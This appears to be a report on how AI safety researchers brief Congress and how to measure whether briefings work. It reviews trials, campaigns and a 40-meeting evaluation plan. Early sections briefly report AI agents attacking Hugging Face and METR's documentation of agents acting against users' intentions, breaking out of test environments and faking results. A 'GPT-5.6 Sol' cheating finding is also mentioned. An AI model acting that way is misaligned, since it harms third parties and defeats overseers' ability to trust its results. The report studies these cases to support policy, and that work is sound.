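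Trump's point about existing powers has some merit. Blumenthal himself said that breaking into other companies could be a federal crime. But computer crime laws generally require intent, and nobody has shown that a person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Hawley asked Altman who would be liable in such a case. Prosecution also comes after the damage, whereas the House members wanted monitoring and independent oversight that might prevent it.

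Johnson had more control over what happened next, because the speaker decides which bills reach the House floor. He had met Altman in June and favoured a "light touch" framework. In August, MeriTalk reported that he wanted Congress to create safeguards without "smothering the whole marketplace with red tape". In the week of the House letter, he cancelled Thursday's votes, so the recess began a day early. This left the letter's signatories no time to get a vote before the election, though it is not evidence that he was avoiding the letter.

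### What had become law by December

By early December, Congress had not passed the general AI safety law that the ten House members wanted, and Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, was still calling for mandatory incident reporting and for government power to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

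The White House had issued Executive Order 14409 before the attack and reached a voluntary accord with AI companies in September, but it had not made the House members' requests binding.

Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China had better prospects. Members were trying to add them to the annual defence bill, where they were more likely to get a vote than in a separate bill. Both Johnson and Jeffries supported the idea, which shows that Johnson was willing to support some AI legislation. Lau and colleagues attribute the latest push for restrictions to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and the government's handling of chip exports.

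The election made safety legislation more likely. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Hawley will lose his subcommittee chair in January, so he will need Democratic cooperation to continue an official inquiry. Blumenthal's interest in the same attack makes that cooperation more plausible.

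### What another research group could copy

METR was ready when OpenAI needed outside investigators. On 28 July, one day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, it had published a description of how an outside investigation could work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to lead or review the investigation of the worst incidents. METR had also documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. A smaller group could prepare a similar plan without special access.

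The reviewers also published quickly, 28 days after reaching the agreement and ten days after their last visit. Their review came out on the same day as OpenAI's account, so reporters could compare the two immediately. It ran to 91 pages, but the three figures that were repeated most widely were on the third page, and congressional offices needed no technical knowledge to use them.

Cotra kept her strongest opinions in a personal essay, which she said did not represent her employer or the other investigators. Members could cite the review without endorsing her view that there might be no further warning. Other researchers can also publish their opinions separately, although a hostile office may still quote the essay to suggest that the review was biased.

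The rest would be difficult to repeat. The attack had a real victim, and OpenAI chose to let outsiders examine it. Most non-profits could not easily pay for $400,000 of model use themselves. The reviewers also had no control over the public warnings from Anthropic staff or the approaching election.

In their September letters, Casar and Blumenthal did not mention METR's June finding about GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, even though it was relevant to their concerns. The omission shows how much a real incident can matter. A group with a similar laboratory finding should still publish it, and keep a short, up-to-date version ready to send when an incident makes policymakers ask about the same behaviour.

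## How to tell whether the communication worked

Groups that brief Congress usually report how many meetings they held, because meetings are easy to count. Finding out whether the meetings changed anything is much harder, and a group that wants to know has to plan for that before the first meeting.

### What each measure can prove

The measures in the table run from the easiest to collect to the most important.

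| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings held | An office was willing to listen | Anyone learned or did anything |
| Unprompted follow-up questions | Someone found the visit useful enough to spend more time on it | The office acted on the answers |
| Use in a letter, hearing question or bill | The finding reached the office's work | The office would have written something different without it |
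| A changed decision | The outcome the group wanted happened | The group caused it |

An office can cite a finding to support a position it already held, as some members probably did with METR and Redwood's review of the Hugging Face attack. It can also misstate the finding, and the citation would still count as a success unless someone checked it. A group should therefore record whether the office stated the claim and its main limits correctly.

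Some successes leave no public trace. If a researcher persuades an aide to drop a badly designed testing requirement from a draft bill before it is published, the public version won't show the change. The researcher's group can keep dated notes of these cases, but outsiders will have to trust the group or ask the aide.

### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a group meets with 40 offices, and 12 of them later write to an AI company or sponsor a bill on the group's subject. If ten of 40 similar offices that the group did not meet also acted, the meetings might explain the difference of two, but chance could easily produce a difference that small.

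The unvisited offices indicate what the visited offices would have done without a meeting only if the two groups were alike to begin with. Usually they aren't, because aides who answer a stranger's email about AI are already more interested in it than aides who ignore it. News may also explain what an office did after a meeting. An office that met a group in June 2026 and called for incident reporting in August had probably also read about the Hugging Face attack.

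Choosing at random which offices to invite separates the effect of the communication from the effects of prior interest and outside news. The invited and uninvited groups will have roughly the same share of offices that were already interested, and both will be exposed to the same news.

Without random selection, evaluators have to rely on weaker evidence. Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former Horizon fellows, who all felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. But people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, and these fellows had reason to be grateful. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a better test.

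The best evidence usually available that a group changed a bill is a dated draft, the group's suggested wording, and a later draft that contains that wording. Someone else may have suggested the same words, but the sponsor's staff can usually say where they came from.

### The Research-to-Policy Collaboration

The best experimental evidence comes from child and family policy, where a team based at Pennsylvania State University developed a programme called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration. It has four main steps:

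1. A member of the programme's staff asks a congressional office what it is working on and what evidence it needs.
2. The programme finds researchers with the right expertise and trains them to work with Congress.
3. The researchers and the office's staff meet.
4. The researchers answer the office's requests, for instance for a short brief, a witness or comments on bill language.

*Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot that matched researchers, who do not lobby, with ten congressional offices. The offices made 79 requests, and about 30 researchers spent roughly 288 hours responding, or under four hours per request. The pilot showed that the offices wanted the help, but Crowley and Scott (2023) acknowledge in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* that it was not enough to show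 that the offices used more research as a result.

Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, report the randomised trial that followed in 2019. They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to either the full programme or a comparison group that received publicly available research material. They also assigned 226 researchers to either the programme or an ordinary training course. Because the comparison offices received research material too, the trial tested what personal matching adds to sending material.

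The team surveyed staff before the programme and about six months later. It also examined the bills the offices introduced in the six months after the work began.

| Outcome | Programme offices compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Introduced a child or family bill that used research language | 23.3% more offices |
| Introduced a child or family bill without research language | 20.8% fewer offices |
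| Introduced any child or family bill | No difference |
| Valued research for understanding an issue | 7% higher (p = 0.04) |
| Valued research for directly shaping policy | No significant difference |
| Valued research for defending or attacking a proposal | No significant difference |

The programme therefore seems to have changed how offices wrote bills but not how many they wrote. It also affected researchers. Those in the comparison group became less involved in policy over the period, while those in the programme did not. Researchers in the programme also learned more about the lobbying rules.

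The main result is less precise than it looks because Crowley and colleagues do not make clear whether "23.30% more" means percentage points or a relative increase. Their percentages fit 92 offices, not 96, and imply that 60 of the 92 introduced a bill with research language. If the two groups were the same size, a difference in percentage points would mean that about 77% of programme offices and 54% of the others introduced such a bill. Under a simple test, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 50. A relative increase would mean about 72% and 58%, a gap that chance would produce about one time in six.

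Getting research language into bills is also a modest goal, since a bill counted whether it cited a study or only called for one. The trial did not measure whether the bills were better, passed or benefited any child. The survey result may partly reflect politeness, because staff rated research soon after researchers had helped them. The team that ran the trial had also developed the programme, although Scott and colleagues cite an independent study in which offices found the researchers' answers helpful and planned to keep working with them.

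Two later experiments tested a cheaper method on state legislators. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, by Scott and colleagues, describes a trial in which researchers emailed state legislative offices up to 75 short research summaries each between March 2020 and March 2021. Legislators who received them mentioned research in over 20% more of their social media posts than the comparison group, though a post commits a politician to much less than a vote does. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, by Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), tested whether adding costs and local figures made state legislators more likely to engage with emailed material on childhood trauma. The effects differed by party, so a group that reports only an average could miss that its material works with one party and not the other.

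### Would it work for AI?

The congressional trial reached the kind of staff AI safety researchers meet, and legislative assistants were the largest group surveyed. Crowley and Scott had earlier studied research language in juvenile justice bills, and they found similar results in other fields, such as substance abuse and human trafficking. But all of these fields are social policy, where researchers can draw on decades of work.

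We have other reasons to expect a different result for AI. About a fifth of the bills that the trial offices introduced concerned children and families, so researchers had plenty of drafting to influence. The programme also began by asking what an office wanted, while AI safety groups often arrive with a warning that the office didn't request. Their evidence also goes out of date faster, and some of it belongs to companies that can limit its release.

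Asking policymakers what they need and then finding the right expert should carry over to AI safety better than the size of the effect. A safety group could do this without much money, especially if several research organisations shared one person to take requests.

No one appears to have published a trial of AI safety briefings or demonstrations on members of Congress or their staff. For example, nobody reported asking members the same questions before and after April's demonstration of models without safeguards. The closest work is an experiment in which Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff emailed state legislators about AI policy. It tested how to get legislators' attention, not whether a briefing changes what they do in office.

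Organisers could test a demonstration fairly easily by randomly assigning aides to two sessions and comparing the models with a search engine in only one. A month later, they could ask all the aides how much the models add to the danger. If the two groups gave the same answers, the comparison had not affected the aides' understanding of the risk.

### ControlAI and eight other campaigns

The most ambitious published evaluation of an AI safety group's outreach concerns Britain. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, compares ControlAI's campaign for signatures with eight other British campaigns, on subjects from climate change to Palestinian rights. It records how many politicians each campaign recruited, how long it took, how many staff it used, and whether it began with advantages such as founders in politics, celebrity supporters or existing public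 sympathy.

ControlAI had none of these advantages and recruited 125 supporters in 16 months, or about 94 a year. According to the evaluation, only two of the other campaigns matched this speed: the People's Pledge, which sought a referendum on EU membership, and the Big Ask, which helped bring about Britain's 2008 climate law. ControlAI was also among the most efficient in its use of staff.

The efficiency finding is fragile. The table divides each campaign's yearly recruits by the evaluation's own estimates of its parliamentary staff.

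| Campaign | Politicians recruited | Time | Parliamentary staff | Recruits per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |

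Zero Hour could have been more or less efficient than ControlAI, depending on whether it had one person or two on this work. The comparison of speed also depends on which legislators are counted. All 87 of the People's Pledge recruits were members of the House of Commons, but only about 46 of ControlAI's were, with the rest in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI recruited about 35 members of the Commons a year, less than half as many as the People's Pledge.

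ControlAI may still deserve more credit than these numbers suggest. Many British politicians already had a view on Europe, while few had considered whether AI could cause extinction. The statement also asked for binding regulation, which is a bigger commitment than joining a parliamentary group. Both differences are hard to quantify.

#### Is it cost-effective?

lgonza and the co-author conclude that funding more of this work is likely to be among the most cost-effective options for people worried about extinction from AI. Their evidence does not get that far. They compare staff numbers, not budgets, and they do not compare ControlAI with research, fellowships or any other way to reduce the risk. They would also need an estimate of how much a signature changes what a government does.

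Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and could comment on a draft. The authors disclose all this and published the work so that others could criticise it. The post seems to have drawn no comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it appeared, so the main objections on record are their own:

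- They cannot separate the campaign's method from ControlAI's skill in using it.
- Signatures are not changes in policy.
- Some politicians might have reached the same view without a briefing.
- Their search for earlier groups of legislators who recognised extinction risk was not exhaustive.
- The speed of recruitment is only one part of effectiveness, and the evaluation does not measure how long support lasts.

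People also disagree more broadly about what to ask politicians for. One commenter discussing *the spectre haunting the ai safety community* argued that the jury was "still very much out" on whether calling for an immediate moratorium works better than seeking support for government testing. The comparison with eight other campaigns does not resolve this, because none of them sought support for government testing of AI.

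The campaign's best evidence of influence is a proposed amendment to a British cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's input. Eleven members co-sponsored it in March 2026, but the Commons had not considered it when the evaluation came out. The group's input had therefore reached legislative text but was still some way from changing a decision.

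Most of ControlAI's contact was with politicians outside government. Between late 2024 and late 2025, AI companies and their allies had 314 documented meetings with ministers in Britain's technology department, and ControlAI had none. A backbencher's signature can add pressure, but ministers decide what goes into most British laws.

In the US, about 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices, over roughly nine months. Andrea says the group has "proven" that its direct approach works. The British figures support that claim if "works" means getting politicians to listen and sign, but they do not yet show that the approach produces laws.

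### The Center for AI Policy

In May 2025, Green-Lowe appealed for donations to keep the Center for AI Policy open. It had about $150,000 left and needed $133,000 a month to keep its ten staff. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* soon reported that the center had shut down for lack of money.

Eight funders had turned the Center down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. Green-Lowe says none of them gave him a specific criticism of its work. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and others had heard from third parties that the Center was not worth funding. Its status as a 501(c)(4) may also have hurt its chances. Such non-profits can lobby much more freely than charities but cannot offer most donors a tax deduction, and another possible funder had announced that it would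 limit grants to them.

The refusals are weak evidence that the work was ineffective. Funders may know things they won't say publicly, and a new donor should wonder why so many declined. But a year earlier, several donors had promised six-figure sums after a single half-hour call. It seems unlikely that they based those promises on careful measurement, and nothing Green-Lowe heard suggests that the refusals were based on it either.

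Apart from the three accepted edits to draft bills, the Center's strongest claim is that congressional offices invited it to propose AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills. An invitation is better evidence than a meeting because the office has to want something from the Center. The Center submitted 15 proposals but closed before it could report what became of them.

The evidence for other claims is weaker. Green-Lowe says the Center helped change press coverage of AI safety groups from suspicion to support, but he offers no count of articles, and the subject was changing quickly. He also points to Representative Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, whom the Center had endorsed as a candidate. Kean later sent AI companies a letter that contained some wording similar to the Center's candidate survey, but that alone does not show that his staff used the survey.

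The Center's cost per result depends heavily on whether one counts meetings or edits. The Center averaged about six full-time staff for not quite two years. At $160,000 per person per year, a rough figure based on its final budget, this would cost about $1.8 million, or roughly $4,500 for each of its 406 meetings. If the three edits were all it achieved, they cost about $600,000 each. The true figures are probably lower, because the first four staff were volunteers. An edit could be a bargain at $600,000 if it ended up in an important law, but none of the three bills passed.

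Green-Lowe expected most of the benefit to come later. He predicted that the staff who already asked the Center for advice would do so again after a serious AI incident. The Hugging Face attack could have tested that prediction, but it came a year after the Center closed. A former staff member later conceded that nobody really knows whether the work made a difference.

A researcher could use the list of 406 meetings to check whether the offices the Center met with later sponsored more AI safety bills than similar offices it did not meet with. Because the Center chose whom to meet, the result would not settle whether the meetings had an effect, but finding no difference at all would be informative.

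### An evaluation plan for 40 meetings

A small research group that expects to hold 40 staff meetings in a year about one finding can do a useful evaluation with a spreadsheet and about two weeks of one person's time.

Before holding any meetings, the group lists about 160 offices with some connection to AI policy, such as a seat on a relevant committee, and puts them in random order. It then invites offices from the top of the list until it has held 40 meetings. If half accept, it will have invited 80 offices and left 80 uninvited. It should randomize the order separately within each party and chamber so that the invited and uninvited offices are similar.

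The group also writes down what will count as success. One reasonable definition is that, within six months, the office uses the finding correctly in a letter, hearing question, amendment or bill, or takes a public step that the finding supports. It then records what all 160 offices did on the subject in the previous six months.

**During.** The visitor fills in the same short form after every meeting:

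- who attended, and their job
- what they already knew about the finding
- what they asked, and what they wanted sent to them
- whether the visitor explained the finding's main limits
- what the visitor asked the office to do

After sending the invitations, the group logs every contact with an office and marks whether the office or the group started it. Six months later, someone who does not know which offices were invited searches the public record of all 160 offices. This takes 40 hours at 15 minutes per office.

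A short survey can pick up changes that never become public. *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers' use of research evidence*, by Long, Green and colleagues, describes a questionnaire given to 80 congressional staff about how they use research, how much they value it and how often they deal with researchers. A group could borrow from it and add one question that tests whether the aide understands the finding. It should survey both the offices it contacted and those it didn't, and expect fewer replies from the second set.

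The group must compare all the offices it invited, including those that refused, with all the offices it did not invite. If it counts only the offices that agreed to meet, it will again be comparing unusually interested offices with ordinary ones. It can publish the totals without naming any office and let one trusted outsider check the records in confidence.

#### What could 40 meetings detect?

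The table assumes that 10% of offices would have acted without a meeting. Using a standard approximation, it shows what share of the offices that get a meeting would have to act for the group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

| Design | Offices compared | Share that must act |
|---|---|---|
| Every invited office accepts | 40 invited, 40 not | 36% |
| The same, with more comparison offices | 40 invited, 200 not | 28% |
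| Half the invited offices accept | 80 invited, 80 not | 27% |
| Forty offices agree, and half wait six months | 20 met, 20 waiting | 49% |
| Five groups combine their results | 200 invited, 200 not (all accept) | 20% |

The third row is the realistic one for this plan. If offices that refuse a meeting act at the usual 10% rate, 44% of the offices that accept one would have to act to bring the average for all 80 up to 27%. Few half-hour meetings are likely to have that large an effect.

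A trial could easily miss even an effect as large as the Research-to-Policy Collaboration's. If its 23.3% figure means percentage points, a trial with 40 offices in each group would have only about a 60% chance of detecting it. Congress, with 535 voting members, is too small for a trial to detect small changes in opinion. CeSIA's head cites a shift of 0.08 standard deviations from a ten-minute conversation, which would take about 2,450 people in each group to detect.

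Making some offices wait for their meeting gives a weaker test, but it suits a group that dislikes turning anyone away, because every office gets a meeting in the end. Williamson's *Supporting Policy In Health with Research* describes a trial that similarly introduced a programme in stages, across six Australian health agencies. The group should use this design only for a finding that can wait six months.

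With 40 meetings, the group will learn more from common outcomes than from rare ones. If half of the uninvited aides can correctly explain the finding's main limit, a trial with 40 invited and 40 uninvited aides could detect a rise to about 80% among those invited. Such a rise would not prove any effect on policy, but if few invited aides could explain the limit, the group would know to rewrite its brief before the next visit.

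The group should report the uncertainty even when the result looks good. If nine of 40 invited offices act and four of 40 others do, the group could report that meetings more than doubled the rate. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about three percentage points lower to 28 points higher, so the meetings may have had no effect. If four other groups use the same definitions and publish their results too, someone can combine all five sets of results and detect a doubling from 10% to 20%.
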